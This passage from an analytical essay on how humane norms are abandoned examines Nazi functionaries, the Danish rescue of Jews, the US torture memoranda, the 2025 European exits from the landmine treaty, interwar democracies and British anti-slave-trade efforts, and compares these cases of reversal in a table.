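Daniel Goldhagen, who used the same records in *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996), argued that the men killed because German culture had long taught them to see Jews as enemies who had to disappear. Browning replied that this cannot explain why people from other countries also killed for the Germans. The records do not settle the dispute. Investigators interviewed the policemen in the 1960s, when admitting to race hatred could have turned a charge of aiding murder into one of murder, so the men had a strong reason to talk about peer pressure instead. Most important here, both historians agree that the commander had enough willing men without punishing those who refused.

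### Protest in 1941 and rescue in 1943

By the summer of 1941, many Germans knew that the government was killing patients in asylums. Families had received ashes and false death certificates, and people living near the gas chambers could see the smoke. On 3 August the Catholic bishop of Münster, Clemens August von Galen, called it murder from the pulpit and asked whether disabled soldiers would be next. Copies of the sermon spread across Germany, and Hitler stopped the gassings three weeks later. He left Galen free because he feared losing Catholic support during the war. Less prominent critics had no such protection. In 1943 the regime beheaded three priests and a Lutheran pastor from Lübeck, whose alleged offences included circulating the sermons.

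The protest had limited success. The programme had already killed just over 70,000 people, about as many as its planners had intended, so some historians doubt that Galen was the only reason for the halt. Doctors and nurses then continued the killing less visibly, through starvation and overdoses, and may have killed more people after August 1941 than before it. About a hundred of the programme's staff moved to Poland to help set up and run death camps for Jews. No German bishop made a similar public protest when the deportation of Jews began that October. The patients had relatives in every parish, while the Nazis had spent eight years cutting Jews off from their neighbours.

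In Denmark, occupied since April 1940, officials and the public refused more consistently. Germany wanted Danish food and a quiet country, so it left the government in place and ran the occupation with about a hundred civilian officials. Danish ministers made clear they would not accept laws against Jews. After strikes and sabotage led the government to resign in August 1943, the German representative, Werner Best, proposed deporting the country's roughly 7,800 Jews. A member of his staff, Georg Duckwitz, warned Danish politicians, who passed the news on. When German police came on the night of 1 October, most Jews had left home. Danes hid them and took about 7,200 to neutral Sweden in fishing boats, while Danish police mostly ignored the escapes or helped.

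The Germans caught about 470 people and sent them to the Theresienstadt ghetto. Danish officials kept asking about them, and most survived. In the Netherlands, where civil servants had compiled an efficient register of Jews and Dutch police helped to arrest them, the Germans deported and killed about three-quarters of some 140,000. The Netherlands also had a much harsher occupation and no neutral neighbour a few kilometres away by sea, so its officials' cooperation accounts for only part of the difference. The German authorities in Denmark were also half-hearted. Best told his police not to break down doors, and the German army did not want to help. The rescue worked because of refusals by both Danes and Germans and because the Jews could reach a neutral country by sea.

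### How far functionaries restrained the regime

The need for cooperation restrained the Nazi state, but weakly. Because of it, the regime granted exemptions to veterans in 1933, stopped the gassings of 1941 and did not impose anti-Jewish laws in Denmark for more than three years. In each case, the objectors had something the regime wanted, such as Hindenburg's authority, Catholic support in wartime or Danish food. Individuals like Kreyssig and Buchmann refused to take part, but others did the work instead.

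When reluctance did become a problem, organisers changed the method. After Józefów, commanders gave Battalion 101 more round-ups and guard duty, which upset the men less, and left much of the shooting to auxiliaries from Eastern Europe. The death camps needed very few killers. At Treblinka some 30 Germans and about 100 guards murdered at least 800,000 people, and they forced Jewish prisoners to do most of the physical work. Many more people had to arrest the victims and run the trains, but each could see his own part as small. If the regime could have replaced even those people, for instance with machines, it would have had still less reason to bargain.

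Military defeat ended the persecution in May 1945. In September, the Allies repealed the Enabling Act, the civil service law and the Nuremberg Laws. West Germany's 1949 constitution barred any amendment to its guarantee of human dignity. It also kept the 1919 article that made civil rights independent of religion, which ICL's *Weimar Constitution (Extracts)* reproduces because it is still in force. Most of the functionaries went back to work. West German courts never issued a final conviction against any judge of the People's Court, the Nazi tribunal for political crimes, which had passed more than 5,000 death sentences.

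## Torture and landmines: bans abandoned under threat

West Germany's 1949 constitution also forbade officials to mistreat anyone in custody. European states had already banned torture a century or two earlier, and many had gone back to it. Planters and landlords profited from taking away other people's freedom, but hardly anyone got rich from the return of torture, or from the decision of five European countries in 2025 to take up landmines again. In both cases, governments acted mainly because they feared an enemy.

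### Why judges gave up torture

From the thirteenth century, courts in much of continental Europe could sentence someone to death only if there were two eyewitnesses or a confession. Few murders have two eyewitnesses. A judge who had one witness, or strong circumstantial evidence, could order torture to get a confession. The suspect then had to repeat it in court, and if he took it back, the judge could order more torture. English juries could convict on any evidence that persuaded them, so English courts never made torture a routine part of trials.

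Prussia abolished judicial torture in 1754, Austria in 1776, France in two steps in 1780 and 1788, and Russia in 1801. The Swiss canton of Glarus was among the last, in 1851. Historians long credited Enlightenment writers such as Voltaire and Cesare Beccaria. *The Painful Question* (2010), an article on torture in Sweden, notes that the legal historian John Langbein dismissed this explanation as a "fairy tale".

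Langbein (1977), in *Torture and the Law of Proof*, traced the decline of judicial torture to the courts. In the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, states began to send criminals to galleys and workhouses. The old rules of proof applied only to death and mutilation, so a judge who was fairly sure that a man had killed someone could now lock him up for years without a confession. Judges therefore ordered torture less and less, long before rulers banned it.

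The dates support Langbein. Beccaria's book came out in 1764, ten years after the Prussian ban, and its arguments were not new. Friedrich Spee, a Jesuit who ministered to people condemned as witches, pointed out in 1631 that torture makes the innocent confess. If that argument failed in 1631 and succeeded in 1754, something else had probably changed in between. But the change in the law of proof doesn't explain why rulers bothered to abolish a practice that was already dying out. In *Torture* (1985), the historian Edward Peters gives weight to moral feeling as well as law. The new rules of proof probably made torture easier to give up, and the reformers then got it banned.

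### Torture outside the courts

Victor Hugo declared in 1874 that torture had ceased to exist. Peters describes how it came back through the police and the army, both of which had grown much larger and had new duties against spies, rebels and political opponents. Interrogators wanted names and plans more than evidence for a trial, so the legal changes that had made torture unnecessary for judges gave interrogators no reason to avoid it.

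Police states hardly hid torture from their own officials. The Gestapo had written rules for what it called "sharpened interrogation". In January 1939 Stalin reminded local party leaders that the Central Committee had allowed "physical pressure" on prisoners since 1937.

Democracies used torture too, especially in their colonies. French soldiers tortured suspects on a large scale during Algeria's war of independence (1954–62), although torture was a crime under French law. Paul Teitgen, a senior police official in Algiers, tried to resign in 1957 because he saw prisoners with marks of the same torture he had suffered under the Gestapo. When the war ended, the French government gave its forces an amnesty.

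In *Torture and Democracy* (2007), the political scientist Darius Rejali argues that democracies led the way in torture methods that leave few marks. Interrogators have a reason to avoid leaving marks when journalists, judges and doctors may examine a prisoner. On this account, public scrutiny changed how officials tortured more reliably than it stopped them. Outside war and national security, he writes, some police forces tortured because their courts relied heavily on confessions, and others did it to control poor or unwelcome people.

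Two democracies also blurred the definition of torture. Britain used harsh interrogation methods in Northern Ireland in 1971 and renounced them the next year. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 1978 that the methods were inhuman and degrading but not torture. An official Israeli commission approved "moderate physical pressure" in 1987, and Israel's supreme court forbade the methods in 1999. American government lawyers cited both courts' rulings in 2002.

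### The American memoranda

The ban on torture looked settled in US law. The Senate approved the UN Convention against Torture with bipartisan support, and the country ratified it in 1994. Congress then made torture a felony. In its 1999 report to the UN, the government ruled out any "exceptional circumstances" as a justification (quoted in Schmidt and Sikkink, *Breaking the Ban?*, 2019). But the CIA had secretly used and taught torture during the Cold War, and a group of Chicago detectives tortured suspects for nearly two decades.

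After al-Qaeda killed almost 3,000 people on 11 September 2001, officials expected further attacks and wanted information from prisoners quickly. The ban on torture still had some effect. Interrogators could go to prison for breaking it, so the CIA sought legal approval first. But the lawyers gave that approval, and *The lawyers' war* describes how officials built an explicit legal framework for methods that their predecessors had kept secret.

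The government's lawyers made three arguments in 2002 and 2003:

1. The Geneva Conventions, which protect prisoners of war, did not apply to the conflict in Afghanistan.
2. Torture meant something much narrower than most people thought. The convention defines it as the deliberate infliction of severe pain or suffering by officials for purposes such as getting information. In a memorandum of 1 August 2002, Jay Bybee of the Justice Department wrote that physical pain had to match that of "organ failure, impairment of bodily function, or even death". This wording came from laws on health benefits, which use it to describe a medical emergency.
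3. The president could override the ban anyway, because the constitution made him commander-in-chief.

The third argument, that the president could set the ban aside, went furthest. The treaties allow no exceptions, even in war, so such a power would in effect abolish the ban. Officials meanwhile said in public that the United States did not torture. Schmidt and Sikkink conclude that the government was secretly attacking the rule while claiming only to interpret it.

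From late 2001 to early 2009 the CIA held at least 119 prisoners in secret, with active help from some forty foreign governments. It paid $81 million to a company run by two psychologists who had helped design the interrogations. But it hired the company in 2005, three years after the interrogations began, so profit from the contract cannot explain the decision to begin them.

### How the programme ended

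In 2004 the press published photographs of American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, and Bybee's memorandum leaked soon afterwards. Jack Goldsmith, who now held Bybee's old job, withdrew it that summer. The replacement memorandum contained a much stronger condemnation of torture, but in 2005 the Justice Department again secretly approved the CIA's methods, which the agency used until late 2007.

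In 2005 Congress banned cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment of anyone in American custody, after a 90 to 9 vote in the Senate. It also gave officials legal protection for what they had already done. In 2006 the Supreme Court ruled that the Geneva Conventions' minimum protections covered al-Qaeda prisoners. Two days after taking office in 2009, President Obama limited all interrogators to the methods in the army's manual. Congress made that limit law in 2015, so a president can no longer lift it by executive order.

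The Senate Intelligence Committee published a summary of its investigation in December 2014. It found that at least 26 of the 119 prisoners did not meet the CIA's own standard for detention. The committee checked the twenty successes the CIA had cited most often and found the claims wrong in every case. The CIA replied that its prisoners had supplied valuable information, but that nobody could know whether other methods would have produced it. The committee's Republicans also disputed the findings.

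Leaks, courts, Congress and an election ended the programme without a lost war or a revolt, which supports the institutional account of how norms survive. But they took about seven years to end it. A federal prosecutor reviewed the treatment of 101 prisoners and closed the last cases in 2012 without charging anyone. During his 2016 campaign, Donald Trump promised to bring back torture. Schmidt and Sikkink, writing early in his first term, thought that objections from military and foreign policy officials were largely why he had not done so.

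### What surveys found

The International Committee of the Red Cross asked people in a range of countries whether a captured enemy combatant could be tortured to obtain important military information. In 1999, 28 per cent said yes and 66 per cent said no. In 2016, 36 per cent said yes and 48 per cent said no. Opposition fell by more than support rose because more people didn't know or wouldn't answer. The wording mattered a great deal, since about two-thirds of people in the 2016 survey called torture wrong when the alternative was to call it part of war. In a 2019 Red Cross survey of people in their twenties and early thirties, 37 per cent thought torture acceptable in some circumstances, even after hearing what is in the UN convention. The question was different and the group was younger, so this figure can't be used to extend the trend.

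The Pew Research Center asked Americans whether torturing suspected terrorists to gain important information could often, sometimes, rarely or never be justified. The share who answered "often" or "sometimes" rose from 43 per cent in July 2004 to 53 per cent in August 2011. In January 2017 Pew asked whether torture was ever acceptable, and Americans split almost evenly.

The timing of the change in opinion matters more here than its size. In 2010 Paul Gronke, Rejali and colleagues collected polls from 2001 to 2009 and found that most Americans opposed torture throughout George W. Bush's presidency. A majority in favour appeared only after Obama had banned it. Officials cannot have been following public demand in 2002. More likely, leading politicians defended the policy on television for so many years that torture came to seem an ordinary subject of party dispute.

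### Which countries' practice worsened

If the most powerful supporter of a ban breaks it, others may follow. Ryder McKeown's *Norm regress*, whose subtitle refers to the "slow death" of the torture norm, called key members of the Bush administration "norm revisionists" who tried to reshape it. The usual theory of how norms develop, by Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink, has three stages: campaigners promote a norm, many states adopt it, and eventually people follow it without much thought. Duck of Minerva's *Death to Norms* (2012) points out that this theory stops there and that McKeown extended it to include regress.

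Sikkink and Schmidt later tested whether the norm against torture was dying outside the United States. They used a database that, as they present it, scores each country's use of torture each year from 0 (none reported) to 2 (systematic). The world average had risen in the 1980s but was roughly flat after 2000. They then compared the forty countries that had actively helped the CIA, for instance by hosting a prison, with the rest. The two groups had similar average scores before 2001, but afterwards torture became more common among the helpers than elsewhere. A jump in the helpers' scores in 2006–07 came almost entirely from countries outside Europe, including Algeria, Jordan, Malaysia, Saudi Arabia and Yemen. Scores did not worsen among the democracies that had helped.

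Cooperation with the CIA may not have caused the difference. A government facing a growing insurgency had more reason both to work with the CIA and to torture its own prisoners, and similar averages before 2001 don't rule this out. Schmidt and Sikkink do have some direct evidence. In 2006, when an American diplomat complained about the torture of prisoners in The Gambia, the speaker of its parliament replied that the world had changed since 2001 and compared his country's policies to Guantánamo.

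Elsewhere the American example provoked resistance. Worries about how the United States treated prisoners delayed the deployment of Dutch troops to Afghanistan by nearly two and a half years. In 2009 an Italian court convicted 23 Americans in their absence of kidnapping a man in Milan. The CIA had sent him to Egypt, where interrogators tortured him. No state left any of the three treaties against torture. Schmidt and Sikkink think fear of prosecution explains much of the resistance, because the governments that objected most had courts that could punish their own officials for taking part.

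### The landmine ban

Anti-personnel mines explode when someone steps on or touches them, and can stay live for decades. In December 1997, 122 countries signed a treaty in Ottawa promising "never under any circumstances" to use, make, stockpile or transfer them. Members had to destroy their stocks within four years and clear their minefields within ten. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) reports that 94 countries have since destroyed more than 55 million mines. The number of states with mined land fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 in 2024. The United States, Russia and China never joined, though for years even the main holdouts mostly avoided using mines.

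Russia has used mines on a huge scale in Ukraine, especially since its full-scale invasion in 2022. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland and the Baltic states recommended leaving the Mine Ban Treaty, and two weeks later Finland's prime minister announced that his country intended to leave too. All five parliaments voted to withdraw by large majorities.

| Country | Joined | Vote in 2025 | For and against | Exit took effect |
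| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Latvia | 2005 | 16 April | 66 to 14 | 27 December 2025 |
| Lithuania | 2003 | 8 May | 107 to 0 | 27 December 2025 |
| Estonia | 2004 | 4 June | 81 of 101 members in favour | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 2012 | 19 June | 157 to 18 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 2012 | late June | 413 to 15 (lower house) | 20 February 2026 |

Latvia had the most opposition relative to its size, and all fourteen votes against withdrawal came from two parties, according to The Baltic Times' *Saeima supports Latvia's withdrawal from Ottawa Convention* (2025). In Lithuania, three members abstained and nobody voted against, according to Meduza's *Lithuanian parliament votes to withdraw from landmine ban treaty* (2025). The treaty had been in force in these countries for 12 to 22 years, with little open dispute by the end. It therefore met most of the tests of a settled norm, but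 support for it turned out to depend on peace with Russia.

The governments gave similar reasons. *Finland votes to withdraw from anti-personnel mine ban treaty over Russian threat* (Ukrainian News) reports that President Alexander Stubb described Finland's neighbour as an aggressive, imperialist state that had not joined the treaty and used mines ruthlessly. *Poland’s Parliament Approves Exit from Convention on Anti-Personnel Mines Ban* (Kohanets) quotes a speech in which Poland's defence minister refused to let any "corset" restrict the country's defence. Estonia (2025) told the treaty's other members that its exit was a "limited and proportionate" response to the threat.

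Anna Savolainen's *Från umbärlig till nödvändig?*, a report for Sweden's defence research agency (FOI), attributes the Finnish decision mainly to a new assessment of how Russia fights, based on the war in Ukraine. Political shifts in Finland and the United States also contributed, as did Finland's population and economy. Arms makers will profit, but there is little sign that they caused the change. *Finland’s Landmine U-Turn Raises Questions About Its Global AI Control Push* (Zaghloul, 2026) reports that Finland plans to buy a million mines for €100 million and does not expect to sign contracts until late 2027.

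### Objections, and who followed

Critics say the mines will mostly hurt civilians. Mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most in five years, and about 84 per cent were civilians (ABC News, *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high*, 2026). The treaty's president received an appeal from 101 Nobel laureates in June 2025 (Human Rights Watch, *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty*, 2025). In *Leaving the Landmine Ban Treaty Puts Civilians at Risk*, Wareham and Lodenius (2025) argue that leaving won't make these countries safer and will weaken the laws of war generally.

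The casualty figures do not settle the dispute, because most of these deaths and injuries happened in places such as Myanmar and Syria, where armies and militias laid mines with few records or controls. Finland could map and fence its minefields, and a Russian invasion could kill far more civilians than the mines would. But nobody knows how much the mines would deter or slow an invasion, and an army retreating under fire would find it hard to maintain maps and fences.

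At the treaty's annual meeting in December 2025, the remaining members expressed "regret". *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, thought that too weak. The treaty had 166 members before the exits. Five left, and no others have followed so far. Lebanon joined, bringing the total to the 162 that ABC News counted in November 2026.

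The ban has weakened in other ways, though. The treaty does not let a country leave in the middle of a war, so Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was "suspending" its obligations. The other members replied that the treaty does not allow this. The rule against leaving in wartime may have encouraged Russia's other neighbours to leave while they were still at peace. In December 2025 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, cancelled limits on where American forces may use mines. Lithuania had already left the separate treaty on cluster munitions in March 2025.

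### Leaving openly and redefining in secret

The five European governments published their reasons, won votes in parliament and gave six months' notice. The Bush administration did none of this when it abandoned the ban on torture. It could have withdrawn from the Convention against Torture with a year's notice, but it would have had to tell the world that it wanted to torture people, and torture would still have been a crime under American law and under international rules that bind every state.

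Secret redefinition damaged the meaning of the torture ban more than open withdrawal damaged the meaning of the landmine ban. The 162 states still in the landmine treaty define a mine as they did before, but American lawyers claimed that the torture ban had always allowed what they wanted, and other governments adopted their terms. Schmidt and Sikkink report that Sudan used the American idea of "illegal combatants" to justify its conduct, and that the Comoros, after an alleged coup attempt, described its treatment of prisoners as "enhanced interrogation techniques".

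But secrecy also made the American policy fragile: once the memorandum leaked, the government withdrew it within weeks. Opponents of the European withdrawals have no hidden document to expose and no illegal act to challenge in court. They have to persuade parliaments that voted against them by more than four to one, probably while Russia remains a threat. An open exit may therefore last longer than a secret one, even though it is more honest and does less harm to the rule for everyone else.

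The two decisions also put different people at risk. The CIA's prisoners were foreigners with no vote, many Americans saw them as enemies, and some were innocent. Their treatment fits the theory that threat erodes inclusive morality. The landmine decisions fit it less well, because mines in Finnish soil would endanger Finns as well as invaders, and the legislators who accepted that risk are elected by the people who would live near the mines.

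## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Finland's legislators gave up a protection that covered their own voters, whereas in the other reversals powerful people took a protection away from people with much less power.

| Norm lost | How settled | Main driver | Time taken | Who decided | When belief changed | What ended the reversal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Peasants' right to leave, eastern Europe | Custom and charters | Landlords' need for scarce labour | About 200 years | Landlords' assemblies and rulers | Unknown | Reform from above, mostly after lost wars or revolts |
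| Abolition in Guadeloupe and Guiana | Eight years in law | Peace with Britain, planters' profits | About a year | Bonaparte and a purged legislature | Afterwards, if at all | Revolution in Paris |
| Routes out of slavery, US South | Never settled | Cotton profits, fear of revolt | About 50 years | State legislatures | After the first laws | Civil War |
| Native nations' land | Treaties, often broken | Demand for cotton land | About 10 years | President, Congress and Georgia | No clear change | Nothing |
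| English poor relief | Over 200 years in law | Cost to taxpayers, riots | 2 years | A Parliament of property owners | Before, among reformers; after, among workers | Wider suffrage, new welfare laws |
| Black vote, US South | In the Constitution, imposed by force | White Democrats' hold on office, cheap labour | About 30 years | State conventions; federal government stood aside | No clear change | Protest and federal law |
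| Jewish equality, Germany | Over 60 years in law | Nazi ideology, after a slump | Under 3 years | A dictatorship | Before, among Nazis | Military defeat |
| Torture ban, United States | Treaty and criminal law, secretly broken | Fear of terrorism | Under a year | Government lawyers and the CIA | Afterwards | Leaks, courts, Congress, an election |
| Landmine ban, five European states | 12–22 years by treaty | Fear of Russia | About a year | Elected parliaments | Before | Still in effect |

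Some of the best-settled norms fell fastest. Jewish equality, poor relief and the landmine ban had been in force for periods ranging from 12 years to more than 200, and each fell within three years of a government's first move against it. The slowest reversals needed many separate landlords, legislatures and registrars to act. The speed of a reversal therefore seems to depend more on how many people have to agree to it than on the age of the norm. The pattern is partly an illusion, though, because a norm that erodes slowly stops being settled long before it falls, so any norm that is still settled when it falls will seem to fall suddenly.

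### Power, belief and law

Power shifted first in three cases. Bonaparte could not send troops until peace with Britain opened the Atlantic, Southern Democrats could not safely rewrite their constitutions until the federal government lost interest in enforcing voting rights, and Hitler needed the Enabling Act. With serfdom, Southern slavery, the expulsion of the Native nations and English poor relief, the people who gained already controlled the law, and the main change was in how much they stood to gain or save. With torture and landmines, fear of an enemy came first.

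In every case except landmines, the people who lost the protection had no vote, had too few votes to matter, or, in the American South, had already been stopped by armed men from voting freely. Their political weakness explains who lost a protection better than it explains when, because most of them had been just as weak while the norm still held.

The idea that people invent a morality to suit their interests fits about half the cases. Beliefs justifying a practice often came after the practice, as with Calhoun's defence of slavery, the fiercest French pro-slavery books and majority support for torture in the United States. But economists attacked poor relief decades before Parliament cut it, and the Nazis hated Jews long before they had the power to persecute them.

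Holding the right belief also protects people less than one might expect. In Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change*, a historian of abolition describes people who learned about the Atlantic slave trade, were horrified, and did nothing. Most white Virginians who called slavery an evil also did nothing about it.

In at least five cases, people lost a protection that still existed in law. The Fifteenth Amendment, the federal law against torture and the treaties with the Cherokees stayed in force. The Nazis never formally repealed the Weimar constitution, and if Niort and Richard are right, no valid law ever restored slavery in Guadeloupe. Anyone who tracked humane norms by reading statutes would have missed most of these losses. The old texts were useful later, but only once an institution with power chose to enforce them. Congress based the Voting Rights Act on the Fifteenth Amendment 95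 years after its ratification, and the Supreme Court relied on treaties with the Creeks in 2020.

Seven of the nine reversals have ended. War or revolution ended three of them, and lost wars or revolts came before most of the abolitions of serfdom. Black Southerners regained the vote by protesting, but they also needed a Congress elected mostly by voters elsewhere. Only poor relief and the torture ban came back through a society's own elections, courts and press, poor relief after 114 years and the torture ban after about seven. That count of two depends on treating the South as a separate society. The United States as a whole ended both disfranchisement and slavery itself, though ending slavery took a civil war.

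### Democracies that survived the 1930s

All nine norms are in the table because they failed, and a list like that can make almost anything look like a cause. Suppose a hundred countries suffer a slump and ten of them abandon a humane norm. A historian who studies only those ten will find a slump every time, and may never notice the ninety that had a slump and kept the norm, because keeping a norm produces no event. Sauer points out that people are prone to this mistake anyway, since bad things tend to be events with dates, while good things tend to develop too gradually to notice.

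The remedy is to look at places that came under similar pressure and did not backslide. In *The Real Lessons of the Interwar Years*, Cornell, Møller and Skaaning (2017) counted 44 periods of democracy around the world between 1918 and 1939, of which 27 collapsed and 17 lasted. In Europe and Britain's former settler colonies, all twelve countries with at least ten years of democracy before the First World War kept it until 1939. Twelve of the fifteen countries with less experience of democracy lost it. Sweden and Finland kept it, as did Czechoslovakia until Germany began to break up the country in 1938.

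The Depression hit both groups, and Cornell and colleagues find that economic crisis by itself made little difference to whether a democracy survived. Denmark's small, open economy suffered badly. On 30 January 1933, the day Hitler became chancellor, three of the country's four main parties agreed on a package of crisis measures. The Danish Nazis won 1.9 per cent of the vote in 1939.

Something other than age may have protected the older democracies. They were also richer and had livelier civil societies, while Germany, Austria and Italy had powerful landed aristocracies. The study uses a minimal definition of democracy, which requires only that parties really compete for votes. By that standard the United States was a stable democracy throughout, although most Black Southerners could not vote.

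Even so, the finding changes how the German case looks, because Jewish equality was much older than the democracy that had to defend it.

Political choices mattered as well. Capoccia's *Defending Democracy* examines three democracies that survived despite strong extremist parties, which at their peak held about a third of the seats in Czechoslovakia and Finland and just under a quarter in Belgium. He argues that the outcome depended on "border parties", the moderate parties closest to the extremists. These parties lose voters to the extremists and are tempted to win them back by leaving the governing coalition and moving closer to the extremists' positions. If they stay, the government can act against the extremists instead of being paralysed. When the leader of Belgium's fascist-inspired Rexists stood for election in 1937, every other party, including the Communists, backed a single candidate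 against him, and he lost heavily.

Special laws against extremists were not enough. Weimar Germany had them too, but it no longer had a democratic coalition able to use them. Capoccia also warns that such laws can themselves produce an authoritarian state if they restrict political rights too far.

### Britain's campaign against the slave trade

Britain's campaign against the slave trade is the clearest example of a humane norm that lasted even though it was expensive. In the years before Parliament banned the trade in 1807, British ships carried 52 per cent of the people transported across the Atlantic as slaves, and British colonies grew 55 per cent of the world's sugar. Britain then spent sixty years trying to make other countries stop. *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (Kaufmann and Pape, 1999) estimates that about 5,000 Britons died in this effort, mostly from disease,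 and that it cost an average of 1.78 per cent of national income a year from 1808 to 1867. By comparison, rich countries' development aid with no commercial strings averaged 0.23 per cent of national income between 1975 and 1996.

Most of that figure is business that Britons gave up. The navy, diplomacy and courts cost only 0.05 per cent of national income and compensation to slaveholders 0.09, while the lost slave trade accounts for 0.55 and lower exports to the West Indies for 0.54. (The listed items add up to 1.95; the total seems to leave out 0.17 for lost exports to West Africa.) The estimate therefore depends on how British trade would have grown if Britain had gone on using slaves, which nobody can know. Britain would also have borne much of the cost through its own abstention, even if the navy had left other countries' ships alone.

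The patrols themselves achieved fairly little. At their peak around 1850, they occupied over 14 per cent of the Royal Navy's fleet, according to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025). The navy freed some 150,000 people in all, while traders shipped about 2.1 million across the Atlantic between 1811 and 1850 alone. The trade collapsed only after Brazil, its largest remaining market, enforced a ban in 1850 under British coercion. Kaufmann and Pape credit Britain with ending about 80 per cent of the trade. Martinez, in *Slave Trade on Trial*, also rejects the idea that industrial capitalism made the trade die out naturally, and stresses the treaties and the courts that enforced them.

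Kaufmann and Pape find that the core supporters of the British campaign against slavery were Dissenters, Protestants outside the Church of England. These Dissenters saw slavery as part of the same corruption as the aristocracy and the established church, and many feared that God would punish England for it. Members of the largest Dissenting churches made up only about 6 per cent of adults in the mid-1830s, but after the Reform Act of 1832 Dissenters were an estimated 21 per cent of the electorate and often held the balance between the two main parties. A general belief in human equality does not explain why the campaign lasted. Most of the British already thought slavery immoral by the mid-eighteenth century, and for decades they did nothing about it.

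The Parliament elected under that act freed the slaves in Britain's colonies in 1833 and cut poor relief in 1834. Neither the slaves nor the farm labourers could vote, but a fifth of the electorate cared intensely about slavery, and no comparable group of voters spoke for the labourers. Even so, opposition to slavery had limits, since in 1846 Parliament equalised the duties on sugar, which let slave-grown sugar compete with sugar from Britain's colonies.

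Kaufmann and Pape chose this case because it was the most extreme they could find, and they think it may be the only clear one of its kind. The case proves that a society can sacrifice a great deal for a humane norm, but it gives no reason to expect that most societies will.

### The Islamic State's slave markets

In August 2014, fighters of the Islamic State, a jihadist group that had seized much of Iraq and Syria, overran the towns of the Yazidi religious minority in north-western Iraq. They executed many of the men and sold women and girls in slave markets in Mosul and elsewhere (Human Rights Watch, 2016). In Syria, fighters sold thousands, some as young as nine, and passed them on as gifts or in wills, according to UN News' *UN human rights panel concludes ISIL is committing genocide against Yazidis*. The group openly defended this in its magazine as a revival of slavery, whereas Bonaparte's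 officers had avoided the word "slavery".

The Islamic State's enslavement of Yazidis was an unusual kind of moral backsliding. Iraq and Syria had both abolished slavery, but the Islamic State had never accepted abolition. A norm can disappear from a place when new rulers take over, even if nobody there changes their mind.

No government copied or defended ISIS's use of slavery. A UN commission interviewed 45 survivors, activists and others for its Human Rights Council report, *They came to destroy* (2016), and concluded that ISIS was committing genocide. It urged the Security Council to refer the case to the International Criminal Court (The Christian Science Monitor, *What the UN's genocide finding could mean for justice against ISIS*), but no referral followed. Local forces with American air support took the group's last territory in 2019, and in 2021 a German court convicted one of its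 members of genocide. The worldwide ban on slavery survived, but many of the enslaved women stayed captive until soldiers or smugglers got them out.

### Optimists and sceptics

Marian Tupy, an analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, expects some backsliding but thinks a full return to old cruelties is "highly unlikely". In *Is moral progress a myth?* (2019), he responds to the philosopher John Gray, who holds that gains in ethics, unlike those in science, can always be reversed. Tupy's best examples are human sacrifice and cannibalism, which have hardly returned anywhere. He says very few people ate human flesh even during the Soviet and Chinese famines. He thinks people would keep some of their knowledge and moral habits if civilisation collapsed.

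However, the fact that human sacrifice has not returned is poor evidence that slavery won't. People gave up human sacrifice largely because they stopped believing that it improved the harvest, so nobody today stands to gain by bringing it back. Forced labour is still profitable. Germany, an advanced industrial country, held millions of foreign workers by force in 1944, when slavery was illegal almost everywhere. A norm is probably much safer if it rests on the correction of a factual mistake than if it requires somebody to give up a profit.

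Sauer argues that moral progress is preserved more in institutions than in minds, but he also explains how people pass it on. He says children learn the norms around them by listening to adults and testing what they can get away with, and people can learn improvements from one another within a generation. To show how much institutions matter, he imagines sending a very progressive person back to a morally backward time, and expects that person to adopt its bigotry quite soon. If he is right, people are poorly equipped to resist when somebody changes their institutions. Germany may be an example, since most of the officials who carried out Nazi laws had served the Weimar Republic.

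Both optimists also cite experiments in which people had to pick out blue dots. As blue dots became rarer, people began to call purple ones blue. People may likewise see moral decline when only their standards have risen. This is a reasonable caution about modern claims of decline, but it can't explain away the restoration of slavery in Guadeloupe.

The pseudonymous writer Gwern argues in *The Narrowing Circle* that people who believe in an expanding circle of moral concern count only the expansions. Ancient societies owed duties to gods, ancestors and graves, and modern ones have dropped nearly all of them. Believers in progress do not count this as a loss because they assume that gods and the dead cannot be wronged, which is the point in dispute. Sauer accepts that circles contract and thinks many contractions are improvements, such as the end of aristocratic privilege. His answer is good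 enough for norms that protect living people, because dropping duties to gods and the dead does not remove those protections.

But some of Gwern's other examples concern living people, such as prisoners. The US Justice Department estimated that 216,000 people suffered sexual abuse in American detention in 2008. Gwern also notes that state torture has come and gone more than once in northern Europe and in China, which looks more like a cycle than a trend.

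His most useful point, which the landmine withdrawals support, is that a country may show restraint only because it is safe. The United States has not executed anyone for treason in decades, but no traitor could now do what Benedict Arnold nearly did in 1780, when he tried to hand a key fort to the British. In the early nuclear age, when spies did seem to threaten the country's survival, it executed Julius and Ethel Rosenberg.

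### Threat, usefulness or institutions

Buchanan and Powell's account, in which safety and plenty sustain inclusive morality, fits the cases of torture, landmines and the laws that blocked routes out of slavery after revolts. It fits other cases less well. The Cherokees threatened nobody when the Indian Removal Act passed in 1830, and the older democracies kept their freedoms through the Great Depression. Fear can bring down a norm very quickly, but whether it does depends on something else.

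Morris's idea that values follow usefulness helps explain why planters kept some people in bondage and drove others off their land. But it is less helpful in explaining why the SS shot workers whom the German war economy needed, or why Britain gave up a large and growing slave trade.

The institutional account doesn't fully fit the cases either, because norms fell in the United States in 1830, in England in 1834 and in five European countries in 2025 while assemblies, courts and newspapers were working much as usual. Free institutions don't protect everybody, but the cases are still consistent with a narrower claim, that they protect people who can make trouble inside them or who have allies there who will. English labourers got better relief after they won the vote, and the slaves in Britain's colonies had the Dissenters as allies. The landmine withdrawals are at least consistent with this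 claim, since parliaments were doing what most of their voters seemed to want.

This version fits the table best, with fear and profit explaining where the pressure on a norm comes from. It is also suspiciously easy to apply in hindsight, because one can nearly always find an ally who mattered or was missing. A fair test would identify the allies first and then check whether the norm held. Capoccia's work on border parties comes close to such a test, but nobody has done one for the nine reversals.

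### Why there is no rate of reversal

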